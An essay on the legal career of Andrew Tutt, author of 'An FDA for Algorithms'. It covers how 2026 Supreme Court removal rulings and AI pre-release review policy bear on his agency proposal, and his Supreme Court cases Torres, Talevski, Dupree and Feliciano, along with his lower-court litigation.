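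The full D.C. Circuit upheld the CFPB's design in 2018, in an opinion by Judge Cornelia Pillard, for whom Tutt had clerked. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). It left the bureau in place but allowed the president to dismiss its director at will.

A commission remained an option until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The Court held, six to three, that the president may also dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer give such protection to members of any commission that wields executive power. The Court counted writing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive powers, and Tutt wanted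 his agency to have all three. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency would not have.

Congress could still create an FDA for algorithms. The FDA itself is part of a government department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner. But Congress probably cannot give the new agency the independence Tutt thought it needed. The Congressional Research Service suggests partial substitutes, such as requiring a supermajority of commissioners for any decision. This would limit a president's control but could also make the agency slow, a serious drawback in a field that changes as quickly as AI. Without such limits, a president could press the agency to approve an ally's product or hold back a critic's.

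### Review before release in 2026

The United States has no such agency, but the government has begun to review some AI models before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies for access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. A writer for Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no basis in statute.

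In practice, companies have had less choice. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of vetted organisations, as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes. Both the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* regard the arrangement as de facto licensing. The administration reportedly completed its review framework in early August without publishing it. Tutt had wanted an agency that issued guidance and standards, so that companies would know what they had to prove. In an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators likewise asked for a public framework based on a statute.

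On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under an accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, which resembles the lightest form of disclosure on Tutt's list.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced the same day, comes much closer to Tutt's main proposal. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). But the regulator would be part of the Commerce Department and rely on independent organisations to verify the models. The bill would also leave stronger state laws in place, whereas Tutt wanted one national standard. A rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators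 inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The draft is partly a response to the possibility of AI that improves itself, which Tutt had put at the top of his scale and considered "probably a long way off". Neither proposal is law. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as formalising the administration's current practice, and do not trace it to Tutt.

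## Court practice: who may enforce federal rights, and against whom

Tutt's arguments in court were made to serve his clients and don't show what he believes. In the Supreme Court, he argued in November 2022 for a nursing-home resident's widow who wanted to sue a public body for violating her husband's rights, and in April 2023 for a prison officer who wanted to appeal against a civil rights verdict. He won both cases. In his 2017 article, Tutt had doubted that lawsuits could control dangerous algorithms, but three of his four Supreme Court clients needed a lawsuit or legal claim against a government to succeed.

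### Suing a state

Le Roy Torres, a Texas state trooper and Army reservist, went to Iraq in 2007. There he breathed smoke from open-air burn pits where the military burned rubbish and equipment, and he came home with a disease that narrows the airways. He said he could no longer work as a trooper and asked the Texas Department of Public Safety for a different job, but it refused. Torres sued in a Texas court under a 1994 federal law that requires employers, including states, to take back returning servicemembers and make reasonable efforts to accommodate disabilities from their service.

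Texas pleaded state sovereign immunity, the rule that people generally cannot sue a state without its consent. In *Alden v. Maine* (1999), the Supreme Court had held that Congress cannot use its powers under Article I of the Constitution to subject states to private suits for damages in their own courts. Congress's power to raise armies is in Article I, so a Texas appeals court ruled against Torres. In 2021, the Supreme Court let a pipeline company use federal power to take land from New Jersey. It reasoned that the states had given up their immunity when they joined the Union wherever a federal power is "complete in itself". The Court agreed to hear Torres's case in light of that decision.

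Tutt argued *Torres v. Texas Dept. of Public Safety* (2022) in the Supreme Court and was counsel of record, the lawyer formally responsible for the brief. His side argued that the states had surrendered their immunity along with most of their military authority. The Constitution gives Congress many war powers and forbids states to keep troops in peacetime without Congress's consent. He also argued that private suits against states would not have surprised the founders, because they expected British creditors to bring some under the peace treaty of 1783.

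The Supreme Court ruled for Torres by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion used the constitutional text but not the treaty. It applied the "complete in itself" test, which the dissent said "even Torres did not press". Breyer warned that if Texas were right, 25 states could protest against a war by refusing to rehire soldiers, and Congress could not authorise those soldiers to sue for their jobs.

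Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought *Alden* had settled the question, because its holding covered every Article I power and made no exception for the army. He also found almost no evidence that anyone at the founding thought the states had given up this immunity. The majority replied that *Alden* itself allowed suits where the states had given up their immunity as part of the Constitution's design. Thomas had the stronger argument from *Alden*'s wording, and even Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority, wrote that the Court's immunity decisions "have not followed a straight line". The ruling let Torres's suit continue but did not decide whether Texas had broken the law.

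Tutt has also represented a company in opposing Texas's claim of immunity. According to Arnold & Porter, he defended an order moving the University of Texas's patent suit against Boston Scientific, a medical device maker, to Delaware.

### Talevski, step by step

State sovereign immunity does not protect counties, so the question in Tutt's next case, *Health and Hospital Corporation of Marion County v. Talevski* (2023), was whether a federal statute gave people rights they could enforce in court. The Supreme Court took the facts from the family's complaint because there had been no trial.

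Gorgi Talevski had dementia, and in 2016 his family placed him in an Indiana nursing home owned by the Health and Hospital Corporation (HHC), a county body. When he arrived, he could walk, talk and feed himself. Later that year he suddenly could no longer feed himself, and he began to lose his English and speak mostly Macedonian, his native language. The staff blamed the dementia. His daughter discovered that the home was giving him six powerful psychotropic drugs, and after a neurologist helped reduce them, he began to feed himself again.

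The home then accused him of harassing female residents and staff, and started sending him to a psychiatric hospital 90 minutes away. The third time, it refused to take him back and tried to transfer him permanently to Indianapolis without first notifying him or his family. A state administrative judge cancelled the transfer, but the home ignored the decision. When the company managing it eventually offered to discuss his return, the family feared retribution and left him where he was. He died during the lawsuit, and his widow, Ivanka, continued it.

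The Federal Nursing Home Reform Act of 1987 covers both complaints. It applies to homes that take money from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. These homes must protect residents' right to be free from drugs used for discipline or convenience, and may transfer a resident only for certain reasons and, normally, after giving notice. But nothing in the act expressly allows residents to sue, so the family relied on Section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue state and local officials and bodies for violating rights "secured by the Constitution and laws". A trial court dismissed the suit, but an appeals court revived it. Tutt had to defend the appeals court's ruling on three points.

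The first was whether "laws" includes a statute like this one, which Congress passed under its power to spend money. HHC's argument went as follows:

1. A spending statute resembles a contract, in which a state accepts federal money and agrees to conditions.
2. Nursing-home residents are not parties to that contract, although they benefit from it.
3. In the 1870s, when Congress enacted Section 1983, outsiders who benefited from a contract generally could not sue to enforce it.
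4. Section 1983 therefore does not let residents sue either.

If this argument had succeeded, it would have ended Section 1983 suits under every spending statute, including the rest of Medicaid.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson rejected the argument for the majority. She found its third step doubtful because contract scholars had told the Court that most American jurisdictions allowed such suits in the early 1870s, and the Court had called that the prevailing rule in 1876. She also pointed out that a Section 1983 suit is a tort claim, so it was unclear why old contract law should limit it.

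The family still had to show that the nursing-home act gave residents individual rights. Most spending statutes do not create rights that individuals can enforce, and when a recipient breaks a funding condition, the usual remedy is for the government to cut off the money. Under *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a provision must "unambiguously" confer a right on individuals. The provisions in *Gonzaga* failed that test because they mainly governed how the federal government distributed funds. The nursing-home provisions appear under the heading of residents' rights, and even their exceptions depend on matters such as "the resident's medical symptoms". Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, agreed with the majority that the act gave residents individual rights.

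The last question was whether Congress had meant other remedies to replace lawsuits. The act provides for inspections, fines and exclusion from Medicaid, and HHC argued that such a detailed system ruled out suits under Section 1983. The federal government, partly siding with HHC, argued that most nursing homes are private and therefore outside Section 1983, so Congress must have considered the official remedies sufficient. Jackson answered that a detailed system rules out Section 1983 suits only if they are incompatible with it. In the three earlier cases where the Court had found suits excluded, each statute had its own, narrower right to sue, which Section 1983 would have let people bypass. The nursing-home act had no such right, and it described its remedies as additional to those under other laws.

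The Court ruled for Talevski by seven votes to two. Alito's dissent concerned only the last point. Congress had capped federal fines at $10,000 a day and left states to design many of the penalties, and he thought damages suits would upset that balance. He also noted that the Talevskis had obtained relief through the official complaints process. But they said the home had ignored the administrative judge's decision, which makes this case a poor example of official remedies working.

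Thomas joined Alito's dissent and wrote his own, arguing that conditions on federal money are only the terms of an offer. If they bound states as law, he argued, Congress would be giving states orders, which the Constitution forbids. Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but left that question "for another day".

In *Court endorses private Section 1983 enforcement of spending clause enactments*, Wasserman called the result a significant victory for civil rights plaintiffs. Arnold & Porter credits it with preserving civil rights enforcement across "a broad swath of federal programs". The decision kept Section 1983 available in principle for suits under spending statutes, but few plaintiffs can pass the *Gonzaga* test. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett counted only two other spending statutes that the Court had held enforceable in this way since 1981. In *Medina v. Planned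 Parenthood South Atlantic*, the Supreme Court (2025) told lower courts not to rely on the precedents for those two statutes. It treated the nursing-home provisions as an "atypical" case that had cleared a "demanding bar".

### When a losing party may appeal

In his next case, Tutt represented the defendant, Neil Dupree, a lieutenant at a Maryland state prison. Kevin Younger said that officers had assaulted him on Dupree's orders while Younger was held there awaiting trial. Before the civil trial, Dupree asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the undisputed facts settle a case. He argued that Younger had not gone through all of the prison's complaints procedures before suing. The judge held that the prison's internal investigation satisfied this requirement, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Dupree v. Younger* explains. The jury then awarded Younger $700,000, according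 to Hunton's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split on Post-Trial Preservation of Summary Judgment Issues*.

Dupree appealed only on the complaints issue, but he had not raised it again at or after the trial. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, dismissed his appeal for that reason.

The Supreme Court held in 2011 that a party who loses an argument about the strength of the evidence at summary judgment must renew it after trial to preserve it for appeal, because the trial produces a new body of evidence. In *Dupree v. Younger* (2023), Justice Barrett wrote for a unanimous Court that a party need not renew a purely legal argument. Trial evidence does not change a purely legal question, so repeating the argument achieves little. The Court vacated the dismissal of Dupree's appeal and sent the case back, which gave him another chance to appeal but did not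 overturn Younger's award. The rule favors neither side in civil rights cases, since a plaintiff can also lose a legal point before trial.

### What "during" means

Tutt's fourth case was a pay claim against the federal government. Nick Feliciano was an air traffic controller and a Coast Guard reservist. Between 2012 and 2017 he spent most of his time on active duty, aboard a ship that escorted other vessels in and out of harbour. Because reservists often earn less on duty than in their civilian jobs, a statute requires federal agencies to pay their employees the difference. It covers employees the military calls up under certain listed laws, or under any other law "during a national emergency". The military called up Feliciano under a law that was not on the list.

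The Federal Circuit, which hears many appeals about federal employment, held that a reservist in Feliciano's position must show a real connection between his service and a particular emergency. Feliciano could have tried to show one, since his orders mentioned the operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. He argued instead that the court's rule was wrong and that "during" simply means "while", which made the case matter to many other reservists.

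In *Feliciano v. Department of Transportation* (2025), Justice Gorsuch accepted the argument, writing for a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court. The government had itself told the Court, in an earlier case about a man who carried explosives "during" a felony, that the word does not normally mean "in connection with". Gorsuch noted that when Congress wants to require a connection, it usually says so, as in "during and in relation to". The government and the Federal Circuit also disagreed about how close the connection had to be, and the statute gave no basis for choosing between their views.

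Thomas dissented, joined by Alito, Kagan and Jackson. He argued that if "during" means only "while", the condition is almost always met, and Congress had little reason to list specific laws as well. The United States has been under at least one declared national emergency since 1933, apart from about a year in the late 1970s. Gorsuch replied that Congress and the president could end every emergency, as they nearly did in the 1970s. The majority's strongest argument was the ordinary meaning of the words, but Thomas's account of what Congress expected when it wrote the phrase in 1991 is more convincing than Gorsuch's reply, even though Congress and the president could do as Gorsuch said.

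Feliciano might have received the money under either reading. Howe reports in *Court rules for Coast Guard reservist in "national emergency"* that Thomas would have sent the case back, because even the government accepted that the orders suggested Feliciano qualified.

Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Brett Kavanaugh sided with Tutt's client in all four cases. Thomas and Alito did so only in *Dupree*. Kagan voted for the veteran in *Torres* and against the reservist in *Feliciano*, while Gorsuch and Barrett did the reverse.

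### Cameras, videophones and phone searches

Some of Tutt's work in the lower courts concerns technology. The main account of his lower-court work is Arnold & Porter's list of his cases, which is selective. For example, the list includes an early court order blocking North Carolina's voter ID law but not the Fourth Circuit's reversal of that order in December 2020.

According to the firm, Tutt persuaded the Tenth Circuit in *Irizarry v. Yehia* to recognise a First Amendment right to record police officers. In *Sharpe v. Winterville Police Department*, he won a ruling from the Fourth Circuit that livestreaming the police is also protected. A livestream reaches viewers at once, so seizing the phone cannot suppress what they have already seen. In *The New Speech*, Tutt objected to powerful platforms using the First Amendment against regulation, which is consistent with helping individuals use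 it against the police.

In *Heyer v. United States Bureau of Prisons*, he represented deaf people in civil detention, which is not punishment for a crime. They wanted videophones to talk in sign language with deaf people outside. They lost at trial, but the firm says he won a reversal on appeal and recognition of a First Amendment right to make such calls. The reversal was difficult to win because appeals courts normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong.

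The firm also says that Tutt has brought claims over warrantless phone searches at the border, but it doesn't name a case or give a specific result. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. But border officers have long had wider powers to search travellers' belongings, and courts have disagreed about how far those powers extend to phones.

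### Challenges to federal agencies

Although Tutt proposed a powerful new agency, he has often represented clients who accuse existing ones of breaking the law. In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. Azar*, he challenged changes to the rules for Title X, a federal programme that pays for family planning services. Arnold & Porter reports that he won a preliminary injunction, which blocks a rule while a case continues, and then summary judgment. The full appeals court took the case without waiting for the usual three-judge panel and upheld the judgment. The Biden administration replaced the rules in 2021. The firm also mentions a Baltimore case over nearly $300 million in annual federal grants, which is probably the same case.

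In another case, a Planned Parenthood affiliate objected to the criteria the health department used to award grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The trial court dismissed the suit for lack of standing, meaning the affiliate had not shown the kind of injury required to sue. According to the firm, Tutt persuaded the appeals court to reverse that decision, consider the criteria themselves and strike them down.

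Such suits are consistent with his 2017 proposal, because a person can want agencies to have strong powers and still want courts to stop them from exceeding those powers. An FDA for algorithms would face similar challenges to its own standards. Law360 also lists Tutt in a 2020 suit by the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists against the FDA, but its public listing does not show whom he represented.

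### No known AI cases

Arnold & Porter's list of Tutt's cases includes none about AI, although the firm calls "An FDA for Algorithms" a "foundational work" on algorithmic regulation in his biography. The legal directory Chambers credits the firm with defending Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, against a copyright claim over training data, but does not name Tutt in its entry on the firm's AI practice. A web search found no later public statement by him on AI, though it could have missed a court brief or a remark at a conference.
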